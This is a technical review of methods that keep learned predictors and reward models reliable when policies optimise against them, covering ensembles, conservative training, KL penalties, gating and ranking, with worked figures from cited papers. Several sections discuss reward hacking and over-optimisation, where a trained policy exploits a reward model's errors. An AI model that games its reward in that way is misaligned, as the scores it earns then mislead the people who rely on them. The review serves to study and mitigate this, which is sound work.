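*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method for updating a language model's reward model without new labels. A reward model normally receives only the text of an answer. R2M also gives it the policy's internal states, the lists of numbers that the policy computes as it processes the answer. An attention layer selects the relevant parts of these states and mixes them into the reward model's own summary of the answer, with a weight that grows during training.

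After each policy update, R2M trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group as a winner and a loser, using the Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term encourages one answer in the group to stand out. R2M updates only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, which takes little extra compute.

The table shows how often a judge preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a fixed reference on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Every version was trained with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average score of the other answers in the group.

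| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% |
| Trained further on labelled pairs beforehand | 32.2% |
| Final layer updated on its own labels | 31.8% |
| Internal states added, no updates | 27.4% |
| Random noise in place of internal states | 26.4% |
| R2M | 38.2% |

The internal states evidently help, but only if the reward model learns to use them. The model's accuracy on a separate set of labelled comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. However, that set contains ordinary answers rather than answers from the trained policy, which are the most likely to exploit the model's mistakes.

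R2M's main weakness is its labels, which can train the reward model on its own mistakes, as could happen with Chen and colleagues' comparator. Huang and colleagues report that R2M also moved the policy further from its starting point, which makes such mistakes more dangerous. Judging by the win rates, however, they don't seem to have dominated the results.

R2M has only been tested on language tasks. An architecture generator's internal states may help a predictor recognise what kind of design it is scoring, but they contain no measurement of how the design performs. R2M might therefore help keep an architecture predictor up to date between batches of true evaluations, but it can't replace them.

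### Conservative training

A squared-error loss puts no limit on a predictor's scores far from the measured designs. Conservative training adds loss terms that make those scores more pessimistic.

*Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) describes PRIME, a method that uses this approach to design accelerators, which are chips specialised for tasks such as running neural networks. Ten choices, including the number of processing units and the sizes of several memories, give about 453 million possible designs. Many are infeasible, for example because the software fails to compile for them.

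PRIME's predictor *f* estimates latency, so lower is better and a pessimistic prediction is a high one. Training minimises

average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² over feasible measured designs
− α × average of *f*(*x*) over mined designs
− β × average of *f*(*x*) over infeasible designs

The first term is the squared error, where *y* is the measured latency. The second term uses designs that an optimiser finds by searching for the lowest latency predicted by the current model. The model is most likely to underestimate the latency of these designs, and the minus sign means that training raises its predictions for them. The third term does the same for designs that the simulator rejected. Most methods discard these designs because they have no measured latency, but including them in training helps steer the search away from similar designs.

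A short calculation explains why the second term does little harm to familiar designs. Let *p*(*x*) be a design's share of the measured data and *q*(*x*) its share of the mined designs. If the predictor could set the score of each design separately, and we ignore the third term, the loss would be lowest when

*f*(*x*) = *y* + α*q*(*x*) / (2*p*(*x*))

With α = 2 and latency in milliseconds, the prediction is 0.5 ms too high for a type of design that makes up 10% of the data and 5% of the mined designs. It is 500 ms too high for a type that makes up 0.1% of the data and half of the mined designs. The penalty therefore falls mainly on designs that look attractive but are rare in the data.

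For designs with no nearby data, nothing in the formula stops the predicted latency from rising without limit, so the choice of α, β and stopping point matters. Kumar and colleagues held out the best fifth of the measured designs and chose the settings whose predictions ranked these designs most accurately by Kendall's tau. They couldn't use squared error because a conservative predictor's values are deliberately inaccurate.

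PRIME was trained on at most 8,000 feasible designs, chosen from the worst of a random sample. The test is demanding because the predictor has to identify designs much better than any in its data. The table gives the latency in milliseconds of the best design each method found for each of three applications. COMs, an earlier conservative method, finds its mined designs by following the predictor's gradient and doesn't use infeasible designs.

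| Application | Best in training data | Ordinary surrogate | COMs | PRIME | Evolution on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 411 | 375 | 252 | 207 | 239 |
| MobileNetV3 | 938 | 576 | 486 | 454 | 501 |
| M6, an object detector | 370 | 180 | 164 | 131 | 120 |

Designs found with the ordinary surrogate had, on average, 1.46 times the latency of PRIME's. In two further tests, removing the mined designs raised latency by 17% and 38%, while removing the infeasible designs raised it by 4% and 11%.

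Across nine applications, PRIME's designs were on average 1.54 times as fast as those from an evolutionary search that used the simulator and had the same number of feasible evaluations. Most of this gain comes from two speech-recognition models, with speed-ups of 5.8 and 6.6 times. On the other seven applications, the average speed-up is about 1.04 times, and PRIME did worse than evolutionary search on two of them.

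Kumar and colleagues also report a 93% saving in simulation time for one application. That figure counts only the time needed to run PRIME's trained predictor, not the time spent simulating the designs in its training data. The saving therefore applies only to a team that already has logs or plans to reuse the predictor.

None of these searches trained a generator. PRIME used the firefly algorithm, which moves a group of candidate designs towards better predictions while keeping them varied, and then simulated the top 256. To use the same loss with a policy gradient, researchers could take the mined designs from the generator and refresh them as it trains, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

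Pessimism can make the search miss excellent designs that are unlike those in the training data. PRIME evidently still found some, since its designs were on average 2.46 times as fast as the best in its training data. Conservative training also can't detect a mistake that the measured data support. If a simulator is wrong about one kind of memory, the first term will train the predictor to make the same error.

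### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several predictors in the hope that a design which fools one of them won't fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ:

mean: (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ)/*k*

minimum: the lowest of *s*₁ to *s*ₖ

variance-penalised: mean − λ × variance of the *k* scores

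With three predictors and λ = 10, the rules can disagree:

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores | 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.72, 0.86 | 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| Minimum | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.790 |
| Variance-penalised | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.799 |
| True score | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

One predictor overrates B, so the mean ranks B above A. The minimum and the variance penalty both correct this. All three predictors overrate C, so every rule ranks it first.

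The right λ depends on the units of the scores. Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for selecting answers with their reward models. In this example, with accuracies written as fractions, a λ of 0.5 would lower B's score by only 0.0025 and leave B ahead of A.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate human disagreement.

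When the ensemble picked one of up to 12,500 answers from the language model, neither the minimum score nor the variance penalty showed any over-optimisation, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

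These results are from 2023 and small language models, but they are still useful because they include policy-gradient training. An ensemble of performance predictors needs no extra true evaluations, and running five small predictors instead of one barely increases the compute a search needs. The main question is whether the predictors make different mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed what happens when they don't. If each of *J* predictors has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error variance of their mean score is

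σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

Averaging several reward predictors reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If each predictor's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of five predictors has an error variance of 0.2 when the errors are independent, but 0.6 when the correlation between them is 0.5. At that correlation, averaging a hundred predictors only reduces the variance to 0.505, and no number can bring it below 0.5. In tests with language models as judges, panels of four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

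Disagreement among the predictors in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If every predictor overrates deep networks by 2 points, the scores are the same as if deep networks really were 2 points better and the predictors were right. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation using only the predictors' scores can identify a shared error. Identifying one requires outside evidence, which in architecture search means true evaluations.

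Those evaluations are noisy, and the noise in a design's measurement makes all the predictors look wrong in the same direction, as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab show that two measurements with independent errors solve this problem. For neural networks, researchers could train each audited design twice from different random starting weights and compute the covariance between the two sets of prediction errors. The noise cancels on average, which leaves the variance of the real prediction error.

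Afrin and Shihab also tested six combining rules on 120 school mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers. The plain mean of five judges picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, the minimum and the variance penalty each for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. None of the other rules was clearly better or worse than the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

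This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' preference for the minimum and the variance penalty, but choosing among 32 answers optimises only weakly against a reward model. The answers also came from a very weak model, which solved 3% of the problems per attempt. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees apply to selection from a limited number of candidates and don't cover a policy that keeps changing in response to the scores.

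Using different kinds of predictor, such as a graph network and a random forest on hand-picked features, should reduce shared errors more than training one kind with different random seeds. It won't help much if the measured data contain nothing like the designs in question, because all the predictors are then extrapolating from the same incomplete data.

### Refusing to use a weak predictor

Sometimes it is safest not to train on predictions at all, because data from a learned model can make a policy worse (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil). DyNA PPO, the method in *Model-based reinforcement learning for biological sequence design* (Dohan, Colwell and colleagues, 2020), therefore uses only predictors that have passed a test.

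DyNA PPO designs biological sequences such as DNA and proteins, which laboratories measure in a few large batches. After each batch, it fits several predictors and uses cross-validation to score them on data they weren't fitted to. The policy then trains on the average prediction of those that pass a threshold before it proposes the next batch. If none passes, the policy learns only from the real measurements.

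A reimplementation in *AdaLead* (2020) sets the threshold at a cross-validation score of 0.5 to guard against predictors that are weak from the start. Between batches, it trains the policy on predictions for at most 20 rounds. To guard against the policy moving towards candidates unlike those the predictors were trained on, it stops early if the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores exceeds twice its value in the first round.

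Both checks can miss serious errors. Cross-validation tests a predictor on designs from the same batches it was fitted to, so a predictor can pass and still fail on the policy's next designs. The stopping rule depends on disagreement between predictors, which can't reveal errors they share. In a stricter entry test, researchers would record predictions for the newest batch, measure its designs, and compare the two before adding the measurements to the training data. This requires no extra measurements, because each batch is used first for testing and then for training.

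While the gate stays closed, the generator learns only from true evaluations and may exhaust a small budget before it has learned much. Lowering the threshold reduces this risk but lets weaker predictors through.

*Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) criticises DyNA PPO for its limited search flexibility and reports that newer methods train more stably and find better sequences. The criticism applies only to PPO, which learns from the current policy's samples alone. DyNA PPO's accuracy test could still be combined with another way of training the generator.

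### Penalising movement

A KL penalty lowers the reward for designs that the generator now proposes much more often than it did at the start. In the form Coste and colleagues used, the reward for a design *a* is

*s*(*a*) − β log( π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) )

where π is the current generator and π₀ is the starting one. If training has raised a design's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the logarithm is 4.6. With β = 0.5 points, the design loses 2.3 points of reward. Averaged over the generator's proposals, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

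The penalty takes little compute, since it needs only the probabilities from the two generators. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting distribution. If training worked perfectly, it would multiply each design's starting probability by exp(*s*(*a*)/β) and rescale, which is the weighting from the three-group example with *b* = 1/β. Overrated designs therefore dominate if β is too small, and most of the improvement is lost if it is too large. Choosing the right value requires true evaluations.

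A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the predictor is reliable on the designs that gained probability. Suppose a broken design starts with a probability of one in a million and ends with 1%, while the other designs keep their relative shares. The KL divergence is only

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08

which is a very small movement. If the broken design's true accuracy is 80 points below the rest, the generator's average falls by only 0.8 points. But a sample of 1,000 proposals will contain about ten copies of it, and if the predictor gives it the highest score, a search that returns the design with the best prediction will return the broken one. A small KL divergence limits how often the generator proposes a bad design, and it doesn't stop the search from choosing one.

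If a generator narrows its proposals to a small, well-measured part of the space, the KL divergence is large even though the predictor may be accurate on everything the generator now proposes. KL divergence also does not measure how similar designs are, and two designs that differ in a single link can perform very differently.

Penalising departure from the starting point is also less useful in architecture search. An untrained controller like Zoph and Le's starts by proposing more or less random designs, so the penalty mainly keeps its proposals varied, whereas a language model begins with useful skills and staying close to it is often desirable. A better reference is the generator that produced the latest batch of measured designs. After each retraining, the penalty then measures how far the search has moved from designs that the predictor has recently learned about.

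### Dividing 500 true evaluations

These remedies work best together, because each prevents some failures that the others don't. The following split is an example for a search limited to 500 true evaluations. It is untested, and the best proportions will depend on the design space and the measurement noise.

| Use | True evaluations |
|---|---|
| Initial training data | 200 |
| Four audits of 30 designs | 120 |
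| Three retraining batches of 40 designs | 120 |
| Final comparison | 60 |

1. Sample 200 designs from the untrained generator, measure them and fit an ensemble of at least two kinds of predictor. Include the designs that fail, with the score the search assigns to failures.
2. Audit the ensemble on another 30 random designs from the untrained generator. If the rank correlation is below about 0.25, the predictions may be no better than chance, so use the first retraining batch now and refit before training the generator.
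3. Train the generator on the ensemble's minimum score, with a KL penalty that uses the generator at the start of the round as its reference. End the round at a KL divergence of 3, or earlier if the ensemble's disagreement doubles.
4. Audit 30 random designs from the new generator. If their average true score is clearly lower than in the last audit, return to the previous generator.
5. Measure 40 more designs from the new generator, half of them random and half with the highest predicted scores. Add them to the training data and refit. Do this even if the round failed, because these designs help to correct the mistake behind the failure.
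6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been three rounds, then run the final comparison.

A KL divergence of 3 is equivalent to starting with an even spread of designs and keeping about a twentieth of them. Three such rounds could narrow the spread to one design in 8,000, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and measurements can correct the predictor along the way.

The audited designs stay out of the training data until the last audit is over, so each refitted ensemble can be tested on all the earlier audits without new measurements. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing the averages of two audits can detect a change of about 1 point. Basing the audit calculation on the gap between predicted and true scores makes it more precise when the predictor's errors vary less than the true scores do.

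The final comparison should start by measuring 40 new designs from the generator with the best audit. Half should be chosen by predicted score and half at random, in case the highest predictions belong to misjudged designs. The five best designs measured at any point in the search should then each be measured four more times, which uses the remaining 20 evaluations. The winner is the design with the best average over those four new measurements. Its earlier score should not count, because a design that came top of several hundred noisy measurements probably had some luck.

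If the true scores haven't improved after two rounds, a third round with the same kind of predictor is unlikely to help. The remaining 130 evaluations would be better used on the designs that the refitted ensemble ranks highest, whether or not the generator proposed them.

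## When is reinforcement learning better than ranking candidates?

A predictor needs so little compute per design that researchers could skip training a generator with reinforcement learning. They could score a very large number of random designs, measure the few with the highest predictions and keep the best of those. This is simpler, and researchers choose the final design by its measured score. Training a generator is worthwhile only if it finds better designs than ranking does, or produces many designs with less compute.

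### Score many, measure a few

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this simple method in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*. They trained *N* random networks, fitted a graph network to the results, and used it to score many other random networks. They then trained the top *K* and selected the network with the highest measured validation accuracy.

The NAS-Bench-101 experiment used *N* = 172, which is 0.04% of the space. Some networks in this space train very badly, so a classifier first removed those unlikely to exceed 91% accuracy, and a second model ranked the rest. This two-stage approach cut the mean squared error from 1.95 to 0.66.

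An evolutionary search of the same space reached an average test accuracy of 94.04% after training 5,000 networks. Ranking reached that accuracy after about 219 networks, including 47 finalists, which made it 22.83 times faster. On validation accuracy, which guided both searches, it was 12.4 times faster. These ratios slightly overstate ranking's advantage, because evolution had already reached 93.97% after 2,000 networks and was barely improving.

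Ranking also compares well with policy-gradient training on a learned reward. Chen and colleagues' comparator search, which uses such training, averaged 93.92% on this benchmark with 423 measured networks, about twice as many as ranking used. The experiments differ in detail, and some of the gap in results probably comes from measuring finalists, which the comparator search didn't do.

The measurements have to be divided sensibly between the *N* networks used to train the predictor and the *K* finalists. With 43 or 86 training networks, the predictor was too weak to pick good finalists. With 860, it was better, but not by enough to make up for having fewer finalists.

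Wen and colleagues then tried the ProxylessNAS space, which contains about 6.6 × 10^17 image classifiers for phones. They fitted a predictor to 119 random networks trained on ImageNet and used it to score 112,000 others that run in 75 to 85 milliseconds. From these they trained 137 that were predicted to have a good trade-off between speed and accuracy. This gave better results than training 256 random networks, and about the same results as the reinforcement-learning search in *ProxylessNAS*, whose rewards come from shared weights. At about 85 milliseconds, ranking found a network with 74.75% test accuracy, while their own runs of the ProxylessNAS search averaged 75.0%.

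But ranking took 47.5 times as much compute as one ProxylessNAS search. Wen and colleagues note that ProxylessNAS needs a new search for every latency target, while one predictor can serve them all. Reusing the predictor saves only part of ranking's compute, because training the 137 finalists alone took as much as about 25 searches. One search takes as much compute as training about five networks, so ranking saves compute on a new target only if it needs fewer than five finalists.

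Ranking can also favor designs that the predictor overrates. In the earlier three-group example, one design in 1,000 is badly overrated. A pool of 112,000 random candidates would contain about 112 of these, and they would take the top places among the 137 finalists. The remaining 25 or so places would go to good designs, and measurement would pick one of them as the winner. A generator trained too long on the same predictor would propose almost nothing but overrated designs. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further than selection for the same gain, which is another reason to measure finalists whichever method proposes them.

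### Two searches on one predictor

Comparisons between whole methods mix up the effects of the predictor, the search and the final measurements. *DCLP* separates these effects better because it runs reinforcement learning and random search on the same fixed predictor. In each round, the search adds the designs with the highest predictions to a shortlist. The shortlisted designs are measured at the end, and the table gives the accuracy of the best design from each search.

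| Space and dataset | Reinforcement learning | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 94.29% ± 0.05 | 94.34% ± 0.03 |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 72.83% ± 0.15 | 73.5% ± 0.3 |
| NAS-Bench-201, small ImageNet | 46.49% ± 0.25 | 46.54% ± 0.03 |
| NAS-Bench-101, CIFAR-10 | 94.14% ± 0.08 | 94.17% ± 0.06 |
| DARTS, CIFAR-10 | 97.50% ± 0.02 | 97.52% ± 0.02 |

The choice of search method made little difference. Random search did slightly better than reinforcement learning every time, but only the CIFAR-100 gap was large compared with the spread between runs. Random search was also faster, taking 0.05 GPU-hours on DARTS compared with 0.08 for reinforcement learning.

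This is good evidence against training a generator to find a single design in these spaces, but the spaces are fairly easy. NAS-Bench-201 is small enough for random search to evaluate a large share of its designs, and random search already does well on DARTS.

Random sampling should do worse than reinforcement learning when good designs are extremely rare. Suppose a design consists of 20 choices with four options each, and its predicted score is the number of choices for which it has the best option. A random design scores 5 on average. The best of 100,000 random designs will usually score 14, and only about one design in a trillion scores 20. A generator that learns which option is best for each choice can reach 20.

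A much simpler local search can do the same. It starts from any design, tries the three other options for each choice in turn and keeps the best, which takes 61 predictions in total. Real choices interact, so a search that changes one at a time can get stuck, and evolution or reinforcement learning may then do better. But the example shows that beating random search isn't enough to justify reinforcement learning. Local search and evolution can also use a predictor, and neither has to train a generator first.

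### One generator for many budgets

A trained generator can be reused, whereas a search normally produces a design for one purpose. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto-aware Neural Architecture Generation for Diverse Computational Budgets*, trained one that takes a latency limit as input and outputs a network to fit it. The training is a policy gradient on a learned reward, and it goes as follows:

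1. Train one large network with shared weights on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
2. Sample 16,000 smaller networks from it at random. Test their accuracy with the shared weights and time them on the target device.
3. Fit an evaluator to pairs of these networks. If both are within the latency limit, it learns to prefer the more accurate one. Otherwise it learns to prefer the faster one.
4. Train the generator on the evaluator's scores for ten latency limits at once.

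During training, the generator learns a list of numbers to represent each of the ten limits. For a limit in between, it mixes the lists for the two nearest. An earlier version of the work, *Pareto-Frontier-aware Neural Architecture Generation for Diverse Budgets* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2021), gives an update that amounts to REINFORCE without a baseline, plus a term that rewards varied proposals.

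This generator was compared, under latency limits for a phone, with separate searches for each limit and with an evolutionary search. Accuracy was measured on ImageNet after fine-tuning the chosen networks.

| Latency limit | One generator | Separate searches | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 78.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| 110 ms | 79.5% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| 140 ms | 79.8% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| 170 ms | 80.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
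| 200 ms | 80.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% |

The single generator did best at every limit, beating each alternative by about one percentage point on average. Guo and colleagues attribute this to shared knowledge, since a good network for one limit often needs only small changes to suit another. A further test with a limit of 140 milliseconds supports this explanation. Accuracy rose from 78.5% when the generator trained on one limit to 79.8% when it trained on ten, though training on 30 brought no further improvement.

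These results favour reinforcement learning more than the *DCLP* comparison does, and they are true accuracies, not predictions. But each is a single figure with no spread across runs. The evaluator also learned from shared-weight accuracies on a tenth of the classes, so its scores may not closely match the final accuracies.

### When does the generator pay for itself?

Let *T* be the compute needed to train the generator, *s* the compute for one conventional search and *g* the compute for generating one design. The generator uses less compute in total once the number of designs people need exceeds

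*T* / (*s* − *g*)

Guo and colleagues report about 15 GPU-hours for the shared network, 0.2 for the evaluator and 2 for the generator, so *T* is 17.2. Generating a design takes under five seconds. They compare this with DARTS (the gradient-based method that gave the search space its name), a faster variant called PC-DARTS, and Pham and colleagues' weight-sharing search.

| Alternative | GPU-hours per search | Budgets at which the generator uses less compute |
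|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 96 | 1 |
| Pham and colleagues' search | 12 | 2 |
| PC-DARTS | 2 | 9 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because these training times exclude testing 16,000 networks with the shared weights. At five seconds per network, testing would add 22 GPU-hours. The generator would then need 4 budgets to beat Pham and colleagues' search and 20 to beat PC-DARTS.

Ranking with the same evaluator would be harder to beat. It also needs the shared network and the measured designs, so the generator adds only its own two hours of training. The generator would use less compute from the 13th budget on if ranking took ten minutes per budget, and from the 131st if ranking took one minute.

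A new budget doesn't require a new ranking, because a network's accuracy and latency don't depend on the budget. Researchers could predict both for a large pool of networks once, store the results in a table, and look up the most accurate network under each new limit. The generator may never save compute compared with such a table, so it would have to produce better designs to be worth using. Guo and colleagues could have built the table, since they fitted separate predictors for accuracy and latency, but they did not test the generator against one.

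A stored table works less well when inputs vary more. It can cover a short list of latency limits, but a system that designs a team of agents for each incoming question can't score a pool of candidates in advance, because the best team depends on the question.

### Designing a team for each question

*Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a predictor to design the links between agents for each question, without a policy gradient. Its method, Guided Topology Diffusion, has a generator that turns random noise into a graph of links in 50 steps and was trained only on graphs that had performed well. At each step, the generator proposes five graphs, and the predictor estimates each one's success and token use. The method uses the best of the five to compute the next step. The predictor therefore guides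 the generation of each graph without changing the generator's parameters.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, teams designed with guided diffusion solved 94.1%, compared with 88.4% without the predictor and 89.7% with a random choice among the five graphs. The method closest to plain ranking generated graphs in a single pass, used 100 predictions to choose among them, and reached 92.2%. Guided diffusion used 250 predictions, which could explain part of its lead. With 1,319 test questions, the two-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

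An appendix gives figures for the predictor's accuracy, which the main text describes only in words. The correlation between predicted and true success was 0.91 on held-out data. The predictor picked the best of five graphs 78.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On graphs that the method itself had generated, a useful check for distribution shift, this fell only slightly, to 72.8%.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of graphs per step. Accuracy was 93.2% with three graphs, 94.1% with five and 94.4% with 20, so selecting from more graphs by predicted score showed no sign of over-optimisation over this range. However, the time per question rose from 7.9 seconds with five graphs to 36.8 seconds with 20.

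Scoring every possible graph would be simpler for teams this small, but this option was not tested. Four agents have 12 possible one-way links, which allow 4,096 graphs, and the predictor is a small graph network that could score all of them for each question. The science questions used three agents, which allow only 64 graphs, so guided diffusion made more predictions than there were designs. Scoring every graph stops being practical for larger teams, because ten agents allow around 10^27 graphs.

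The predictor's training data took about 400,000 tokens to collect. On GSM8K, guided diffusion used 4.8 million tokens and G-Designer used about 15% more, a difference of roughly 550 tokens per question. If we ignore the tokens used to train G-Designer, guided diffusion saves as many tokens as the data collection used after about 730 questions, which a system in regular use would easily reach.

*Codebook Agent* (2026) aims to speed up the design step. It selects from a set of learned codes in 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 301 to 396 milliseconds for iterative generators. This saves little time per question relative to the several seconds a team typically takes to answer, but it adds up to 83 to 109 hours over a million questions.

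### Predictors inside a tree search

*AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a predictor to search for one good agent system per task. A design consists of a workflow and optional parts for memory, planning and tool use. The predictor is a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 220 measured designs. The first of these designs covered every pairing of options for two parts. A statistical model then chose the rest, half of which it expected to do well and half badly.

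The search grows a tree of designs. To extend a branch, a language model first swaps one part for an existing alternative, then writes a new version of a part, then revises the design in response to its failures. Each stage produces several candidates, and only the one with the highest predicted score goes on to the next stage.

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 8.34% over earlier methods on seven benchmarks and describe the predictor as highly accurate. They held out 22 of the 220 designs for testing. With so few designs, a predictor that ranks at random gets a Kendall's tau between about −0.3 and 0.3 in 95% of tests, so this test alone can give only a rough estimate of ranking ability.

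The search compares predicted with measured performance and is more likely to continue from designs where the two disagree, whereas a conservative predictor would steer it away from uncertain designs. This preference makes sense when the search keeps measuring designs, because the measurements soon reveal mistaken predictions. In policy-gradient training on predictions alone, the same preference would push the generator towards designs that the predictor misjudges.

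*SHIFT* (2026) also relies on real runs, since it learns from search and from executed designs. Like guided diffusion and AgentSwift, it uses no policy gradient on a predictor's score. The success of such systems supports using predictors for agent teams in general, but it provides little evidence about whether the predictors' scores would be safe as rewards.

### When proposing a design is slow

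The argument for ranking assumes that candidates are as easy to produce as they are to score. This is true of random neural networks but not of designs written by a language model, which can take seconds each to generate. When candidates are slow to generate, reinforcement learning can save time by raising the share of good designs.

Suppose 1% of an untrained model's designs are good, training raises this to 50%, and each design takes five seconds to write. The model needs 100 attempts on average to write a good design before training and two afterwards, so training saves 490 seconds per task. If training uses 1,000 updates with 64 designs each, writing those designs takes 320,000 seconds. The savings make up for this after about 650 tasks, if the predictor can recognise a good design.

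Training helps much less when the untrained model is already fairly good. In Song and colleagues' work on standard cells, training raised the share of failed cells that the model could fix from 53.0% to 77.3%. If attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts by the untrained model would succeed about 78% of the time. Some cells are harder than others, so attempts at the same cell aren't independent, and matching the trained model would probably take more than two. Even so, a handful of attempts might have been enough, with a check on each.

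Both methods need some true scores. *ArchEval* (2026) deals with language-model agents that have no simulator and write their own surrogates. If nobody can measure any of the designs, nobody can compare finalists or run an audit, and a longer search of either kind only finds designs that fit the agent's assumptions more closely. A few real measurements would then help more than a better search method.
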